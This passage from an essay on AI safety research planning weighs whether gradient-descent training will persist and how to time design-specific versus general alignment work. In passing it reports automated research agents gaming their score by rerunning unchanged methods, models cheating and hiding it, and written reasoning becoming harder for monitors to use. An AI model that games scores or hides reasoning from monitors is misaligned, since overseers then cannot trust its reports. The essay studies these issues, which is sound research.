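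A learning rule other than gradient descent would break the stable level, but it would have to compete with backpropagation, which computes the gradient in a single backward sweep. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nudging each weight separately would take 1.6 trillion runs of the network for one training step. Developers could instead estimate the gradient by nudging all the weights at once in k random directions. The estimate would have a cosine of about √(k/N) with the true gradient, where N is the number of weights and a cosine of 1 means the same direction. Even a cosine of 0.1 would take 16 billion runs.

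This calculation is pessimistic because many directions barely affect what a network does. OpenAI researchers trained game-playing networks in roughly this way in 2017, with far fewer weights. Their method also estimates a smoothed gradient, so it is arguably still gradient descent. Geoffrey Hinton proposed another borderline method in 2022, in which each layer learns from its own score, using gradients within the layer but no backpropagation through the whole network. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier system with either method. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes training as gradient descent with backpropagation, commonly with the Adam and AdamW update rules.

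Neuromorphic hardware means chips that imitate the brain's circuits, often with neurons that send brief spikes. Genewein and colleagues mention it, along with analog computing, as a possible source of large energy savings. The four levels used here describe the system rather than the hardware that runs it, but neuromorphic hardware could force changes in those levels. A spiking neuron outputs nothing until its input crosses a threshold, then sends a spike. The slope is zero on either side of the threshold, so backpropagation has no gradient to pass to earlier layers. Engineers often treat the jump as a smooth curve when they compute slopes, which lets them keep using a form of gradient descent.

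Analog chips could also make a safety test of one copy of a model weaker evidence about the other copies. Digital weights can be copied exactly, which Genewein and colleagues list among the main advantages of digital intelligence. Analog chips vary slightly, so weights tuned to one chip might not work the same way on another.

Of these five proposals, therefore, only a new learning rule would necessarily end the stable level. New hardware might end it if engineers couldn't adapt gradient descent to that hardware.

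### A naive estimate

The record since 2012 also allows a crude calculation. Let p be the chance that the stable level breaks in any given year, and suppose that before 2012 every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of n unbroken years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long unbroken record makes small values of p more plausible. Averaging over all the values of p, weighted in this way, gives the chance of m more unbroken years:

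∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With 14 unbroken years, the chance of ten more is 15/25, or 60%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting dates.

| Description | Counted from | Unbroken years by 2026 | Chance of ten more | Chance of lasting until 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models are pretrained transformers, fine-tuned in stages, then frozen | 2022 | 4 | 33% | 15% |
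| Frontier systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent | 2012 | 14 | 60% | 34% |
| Neural networks trained by gradient descent are in practical use | 1989 | 37 | 79% | 57% |

The year 2055 comes from Karpathy's 2022 forecast, which he set 33 years ahead because the digit reader he had rebuilt was 33 years old. If the lessons of that exercise held, networks would keep their basic design, but both they and their data sets would grow about ten-million-fold. A personal device would train a 2022 frontier model in about a minute, and changes to details such as the loss and update rule would roughly halve the model's errors. He also thought that most people would have stopped training networks and would instead ask one enormous model, in English, to do things.

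The naive rule supports this forecast less than its equal past and future spans suggest. In 2022, with 33 years on record, the chance that the level would last another 33 years, to 2055, was 34/67, or 51%. That chance has since risen to 57%, but it is 34% if the record is counted from 2012.

### Why the estimate deserves little trust

The largest problem is that people chose the description after seeing that it had lasted. In 2011 a vision researcher could have chosen "hand-designed features with a fitted classifier". If that approach had led the field for 20 years, the same rule would have given it a 68% chance of leading for ten more, but neural networks began to replace it the next year, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

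The 79% figure has another weakness. The longer record shows that neural networks stayed in use, but not that they will stay at the frontier, because they mostly did not lead from 1989 until 2012.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption about p, the yearly chance of a break. Treating every value of p as equally likely implies a 50% chance of a break in the first year, which is oddly high for a whole way of building AI. If instead every value from 0 to 10% is equally likely, the chance of ten more years after 14 years without a break is about 70%.

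Measuring time by the amount of research done, instead of in years, makes a much bigger difference. The rule treats every year alike, although far more people and computers worked on AI in 2026 than in 2012. If the chance of a break depends on the amount of research done, and research grows by 20% a year, the next ten years would contain between five and six times as much research as the last 14, and the chance of the stable level lasting through them would drop to about 15%. But the extra research could also make a break less likely, since most of it goes into improving neural networks, which makes them harder to beat.

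The calculation therefore gives anything from 15% to 79%, depending on choices that can't be settled from the record. Shah and colleagues' arguments about money, chips and the lack of a rival are a better guide, at least for the next few years, and they make a break before 2030 look unlikely. More tentatively, the stable level seems more likely than not to last into the mid-2030s, because most of the proposed successors would keep it. Beyond that, nobody has good evidence either way.

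### Would AI researchers hasten a break?

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, which could make the stable level last longer or shorter than forecast. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if neural networks trained by gradient descent turn out to be insufficient, even AI systems below human level could speed up the search for a successor.

Their main argument is that the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and one study estimates that keeping up the historical rate of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run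 18 times as many AI systems as researchers after about 15 months.

AI could also make it easier to switch to a new paradigm. Part of the current paradigm's head start is its software, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI helped translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. That would help a successor that needed new software, but not one that needed new chips.

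The main obstacle to a new paradigm is testing. Genewein and colleagues note that a new paradigm may show its worth only at large scale, and reaching that scale takes investment and engineering that may not suit it. More AI researchers would produce more ideas to test, but running them would use computers needed for the tests. An automated search that keeps whatever scores best in small experiments could also discard the right idea, as it would have discarded Karpathy's miniature transformer.

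AI systems that do research may also be better at recombining ideas than at inventing them. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Even if they are right, recombination can still produce much progress in AI research. The transformer, for example, largely recombined parts from translation systems and image networks.

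Automated research will therefore probably speed up changes to architectures and recipes first, since researchers can test many of those with little computing power. It could also end the stable level sooner, but only if developers are willing to spend large amounts of computing power on methods that look worse at first. The best early sign of a break would be a rival method that gains on gradient descent each time researchers test both at a larger scale, as the transformer gained on the LSTM.

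## At which level should research done years ahead be aimed?

A researcher who starts a safety project in 2026 may wait ten years before anyone needs the result. By then the architecture and training recipe will probably have changed, but gradient descent will more likely than not still be in use. More general research is less likely to become obsolete when these change, but it gives developers less to apply to any one system. The best-known argument about how early to do such work does not mention neural networks.

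### Nearsightedness

Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, that early work on a distant risk can achieve less than later work because people see distant risks poorly. He called this effect nearsightedness. His example was someone who thinks AI is the largest threat to humanity's survival and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another threat mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have helped more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the problem better.

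Ord guessed, without data, that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. If the value falls at a steady rate, losing nine-tenths of it over that period means losing about 7% to 9% a year.

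He named three kinds of work that are worth more when done early:

- Course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The earlier the correction, the more later work benefits.
- Self-improvement, such as training or a better-run organisation. The gains last, so an early start leaves more years to use them.
- Growth, which increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work.

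He thought it quite plausible that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He also gave one reason to start the research itself early, which he called serial depth. Some research may have to proceed in order, however many people join in, just as builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper until they finish the ninth. He was least sure of this argument, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

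Ord thought some early research on specific risks was worthwhile, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible or to make a field respectable enough to attract others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay thought he still undervalued it. The commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about it attracts people who like to talk, and that trying something concrete teaches things that planning can't.

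Ord's essay contrasts specific research with general-purpose resources such as money, skill and influence. Research at the stable level falls between the two. It could still turn out to address the wrong risk, but a new attention mechanism or training stage is much less likely to make it useless.

### What changed by 2026

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His 2014 argument assumed a date several decades away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. But he thinks the median is a poor summary of his view, because his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He recommends that everyone plan with a similarly broad distribution, since informed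 experts still disagree by decades.

This weakens the 2014 case for delay in one way, because waiting until a risk is close only works if people can tell when it is close. Ord expects the uncertainty to remain until the events are already happening. He also thinks AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which raises the value of direct work now.

Ord offers a simple correction for research that takes years to produce results. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its original value. In a later interview, reported in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said such a project might lose 20% or even 50%. Either loss is small if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. His examples of worthwhile long projects include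 international treaties and alternatives to current alignment methods, and his 2026 essay also lists foundational research and new research fields.

Both figures measure only the chance that AI arrives too soon. There is also a danger that it could arrive late and look different from today's AI. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and advises anyone planning for 2035 to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world.

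### The case for aiming at the stable level

In 2016 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, argued that alignment research should mostly assume prosaic AGI, his term for AI that can do what people do, built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Alignment research on this assumption is called prosaic alignment. The term originally covered more than one kind of model. Christiano argued that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on architecture, optimisation strategy and similar details, so researchers could work on them before those details were known.

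He also put a limit on how much value research could lose from not knowing the details. Suppose three designs are possible, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different approach to safety. A researcher who works on the most likely design has a 50% chance of having picked the right one, so knowing the answer in advance would at most double the expected value of the work. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance of the most likely design. A tenfold gain, like the one in Ord's guess, would be possible only if no design had more than a 10% chance. The two estimates are compatible, because Ord was also counting the chance of working on the wrong risk or duplicating someone else's work.

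Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and thought that was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He believed that people in 1990, if asked how AGI might be built, could have given the same cluster of methods a 10% to 20% chance, and more if someone had named it for them. He also expected any AGI that needed new ideas to reuse many of the old techniques and so share many of the safety problems.

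His forecast of the training recipe was partly wrong. He expected a superhuman prosaic system to come from reinforcement learning, which developers now use only after pretraining. Preference learning still carried over, as one would expect of work aimed at a level above the recipe.

Research this general was far from practical use, though. Christiano admitted that none of the alignment proposals of 2016 was ready to build, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. Preference learning became useful to developers only after years of further work on particular models. Some researchers also thought that nobody could align a system of this kind, however early the work began. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every method anyone might try. If alignment were impossible, he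 added, people would need to know early, because safety would then depend on agreements not to build such systems.

### The case for aiming above it

The best-known sceptics worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), focused on problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, so the answers should help whether such AI came in ten years or a hundred.

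Soares and Fallenstein's main analogy was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about a chess-playing automaton and argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every sequence of moves to its end and working backward. No computer can do this for a whole game, but the description makes clear what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They argued that people must know exactly which problem a practical system is meant to solve before they can have justified confidence in it.

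In the existing theory, an ideal learner sits outside its environment and receives observations from it, but a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world it is learning about. One problem Soares and Fallenstein posed was what the correct rule for learning is in that case. This question doesn't depend on whether the AI is a neural network.

MIRI did not keep entirely to this level. It announced in 2016 that half its team would spend most of their time for at least a year on aligning advanced machine learning systems (MIRI, 2016). The talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) granted that future AGI could plausibly have much in common with the machine learning of the time. But *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimisation, an alternative to gradient descent designed from the start to be transparent. MIRI thought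 that even if current systems became much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the online supplement to their later book, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall arguing at the time that gradient descent was not a hopeful basis for a friendly superintelligence. The 2018 statement supports this.

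The strongest argument for MIRI's position is that a method can stay in use for years and still be a bad way to build AI. Researchers who aim at gradient descent because it will last are accepting as fixed that the networks it produces are opaque and that training leaves their goals undetermined. If those problems have no adequate solution, more years of work on them won't help, and the useful research is whatever would let people build AI in some other way or understand why they should stop.

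The main difficulty is that an alternative to gradient descent makes AI safer only if developers use it, and they have little reason to use a method that can't compete. MIRI conceded in its 2018 update that most outsiders would see its new work as having no practical interest, and that its new optimisation methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. It hoped that its ideas would clear up confusions in how people think about AI, which it called deconfusion, and that future developers would benefit whatever they built. This is possible but hard to check from outside, because the evidence was, as MIRI acknowledged, mostly abstract arguments, and MIRI had decided not to publish the technical details. Its later turn to policy is consistent with its pessimism about gradient descent, but also means the programme never had a practical test.

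### Studying today's models and deferring the rest

A third group thinks the level matters less than having a real system to examine. They study current models closely and leave later problems until there is more evidence. The best argument for this is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, because researchers who work on an existing model don't have to guess whether its design will exist. They can also run experiments and quickly learn whether an idea works.

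Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the current approach to AI, think that existing models could occupy researchers for decades. Their book's supplement lists cases such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users, and models that cheat and reportedly try to hide it. Nobody knows exactly what happened inside these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a reason to stop building more powerful ones, whereas most people who study current models expect development to continue.

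Findings from close study of one system may not last. Written reasoning, for example, has become harder for monitors to use. But such study can also produce findings that apply to other systems. Researchers discovered induction circuits in particular transformers, and later work found a similar computation in Mamba. Testing a result on a second design takes far less work than finding it, and helps researchers judge how long they can rely on it.

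Deferral is harder to defend because it assumes there will be time later. If design-specific work takes three years and the design becomes clear only one year before the danger, waiting for the design means finishing too late. Supporters of deferral can answer that by then AI systems will do most of the research, and much faster.

### Leaving it to automated researchers

The best evidence for that answer comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out mostly at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five automated researchers, each trying to fix one alignment failure in a small open-weight model. The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The process went like this:

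1. Four agents reviewed the published literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Each automated researcher proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and posted the result for the whole team. The cycle then repeated for up to 48 hours.

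The score was the geometric mean, across tests, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that made no progress on even one test would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only on the easy tests.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues had 28 safety researchers spend up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures, and the automated teams overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the automated teams, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the teams' score is the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is clearer, since an automated researcher costs about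 $4 an hour and a human one $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produce training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, after 60 hours this had closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker than the first because the agents were optimising against the same kind of test used for the final score, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

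The study also gives a reason not to defer everything, because the agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 approach. In a single trial without the literature review, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People had also chosen the ten failures and built the tests. If researchers had left sycophancy to automated systems, those systems would have had less to start from.

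The agents cheated rarely, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught this partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, which may not be possible in the future.

### Which research is hard to delegate?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, UK AI Security Institute) explains why success on measurable failures may not extend to the rest of alignment. It assumes that the automated researchers have no hidden aims and do not sabotage the work. Even then, some tasks are difficult because nobody can specify a correct answer in advance and human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether a set of honesty tests shows that a much stronger model is safe.

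Combining evidence from several safety tests helps less when the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they fail together because they rest on the same false assumption, all three miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. The conclusion can then be badly wrong even if each test is carried out perfectly. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with automated researchers, because copies of one model share weights and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

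Training also makes the errors harder to spot. If people reward research that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will be ones people tend to miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they may not be discovered until a dangerous system is released.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly because automation is safer there, citing Bowkis and colleagues. They list failures that nobody has thought to test for as an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar distinction in 2014 by limiting their agenda to problems that people could not safely hand over to machines. So a researcher planning ahead has good reason to leave well-measured failures of current models to automated systems, and to work now on judging evidence and on failures without tests.

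Deferral also depends on companies doing what they plan. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra, AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety when it matters, but none has committed to a specific share.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A small calculation shows how these arguments depend on time. The value of a piece of research is its usefulness if the design still matches, multiplied by the chance that it does. If that chance decays exponentially, the value after t years is:

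value = usefulness × e^(−kt)

Here k is the yearly decay rate. Let design-specific work have a usefulness of 5 and a decay rate of 30%, and let stable-level work have a usefulness of 1 and a rate of 2%. With these rates, the chance that a design still matches is 74% after one year and 5% after ten, while the chance that the stable level still holds after ten years is 82%. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when

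5 × e^(−0.30t) = e^(−0.02t), so t = ln 5 / (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ 5.7 years

Design-specific work is worth more before that point and stable-level work after it. The next table applies this rule to several forecast dates, counting from 2026. The first four forecasts come from Ord's 2026 essay and the last from his 2014 essay. They are for somewhat different kinds of advanced AI.

| Years ahead | A forecast for that date | Design-specific | Stable level |
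|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2028) | The single likeliest year for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo | 2.74 | 0.96 |
| 4 (2030) | Kokotajlo's median | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| 12 (2038) | Ord's median | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 19 (2045) | The median of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 24 (2050) | The median of leading researchers in the survey Ord cited in 2014 | 0.004 | 0.62 |

All four inputs are illustrative, and the break-even point moves a lot when they change.

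| Change to the inputs | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 years |
| Design-specific work is twice as useful as stable-level work, instead of five times | 2.5 years |
| It is ten times as useful | 8.2 years |
| Designs change faster (50% a year) | 3.4 years |
| Designs change more slowly (15% a year) | 12.4 years |
| The stable level is less secure (5% a year) | 6.4 years |
| Both of the rates implied by the naive persistence estimate (11% and 5%) | 27 years |

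The decay rate of design-specific work has the largest effect, and it varies from project to project. A method that depends on readable reasoning could lose its value within a few years, while one that needs only a pretrained transformer might decay at a rate closer to the 11% in the last row. The 2% rate for the stable level is optimistic, since it implies a slightly better chance of surviving ten years than the most favourable naive estimate. But raising it to 5% moves the break-even point by less than a year.

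The automated researchers affect the usefulness figure. If they can produce design-specific fixes with little effort once a design is known, fixes that people make in advance are less useful, which would bring the break-even point closer.

MIRI's disagreement is also about usefulness. Its researchers doubted that work on aligning systems trained by gradient descent would succeed, though they didn't expect gradient descent to disappear quickly. In the model, their doubt means replacing the usefulness of 1 with something near zero. More abstract work that never decays but has a usefulness of only 0.1 would overtake design-specific work after 13 years, and stable-level work with a usefulness of 1 after 115 years. Aiming above the stable level therefore requires a strong reason to think that stable-level work will fail, and the prospect of a long wait isn't enough.

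### Planning with a broad forecast

A single arrival date gives only part of the answer. Ord forecasts about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years, 10% in years 3 to 5, 30% in years 5 to 12, 40% in years 12 to 100 and 10% after that. If we take a typical date in each period and average the values using these probabilities, design-specific work has an expected value of about 0.59 and stable-level work about 0.63.

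That is nearly a tie, although at Ord's median date stable-level work is worth almost six times as much. Design-specific work gets about four-fifths of its expected value from the one-in-five chance that AI arrives within five years. With Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, the same method puts design-specific work clearly ahead, at about 1.6 to 0.9. If the stable level decays at 5% a year, design-specific work also leads on Ord's forecast. A long median forecast is therefore a weaker argument for general research than it seems, because the chance of early arrival adds so much to the expected value of design-specific work.

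But the averages assume that a researcher makes this choice only once. If AI turns out to be far off, people can do design-specific work later, on whatever design exists by then. If it arrives in 2029, they won't have that chance. This difference fits Ord's recommendation to Wiblin that the field as a whole cover every plausible date, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do. Someone who can improve the safety of current models should keep doing so, and someone with a rare chance to build a new line of research over a decade shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first.

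### What the model leaves out

The calculation counts only the value of the research result. A student who spends two years on a method for one transformer may also learn to design careful experiments, which Ord called self-improvement, and can use that skill on the next architecture. The total loss is then smaller than the loss in the method's value. Skills can also go out of date. Someone who learned in 2010 to design image features by hand had to retrain within a few years, but their knowledge of statistics and testing was still useful.

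Field-building is harder to quantify. Ord's 2026 essay gives the example of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field when the two met ten years earlier, and which now has hundreds of practitioners. An early research agenda can likewise recruit people into a field even if its technical proposals fail. This can also do harm, because a field that grows around the wrong problem may be slow to leave it. Ord's point about course setting applies here, and occasionally checking whether methods work on new designs takes little effort and can help reveal a mistake early.

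The model also assumes that research has no influence on which designs developers choose. But developers kept their later models compatible with preference learning, which shows that research can have such an influence. Work on monitoring could have a similar effect if developers decided to keep written reasoning readable. In such cases, the chance that research matches later designs depends partly on the researchers, and making a method cheap and easy to adopt could do more to keep it in use than making it general.
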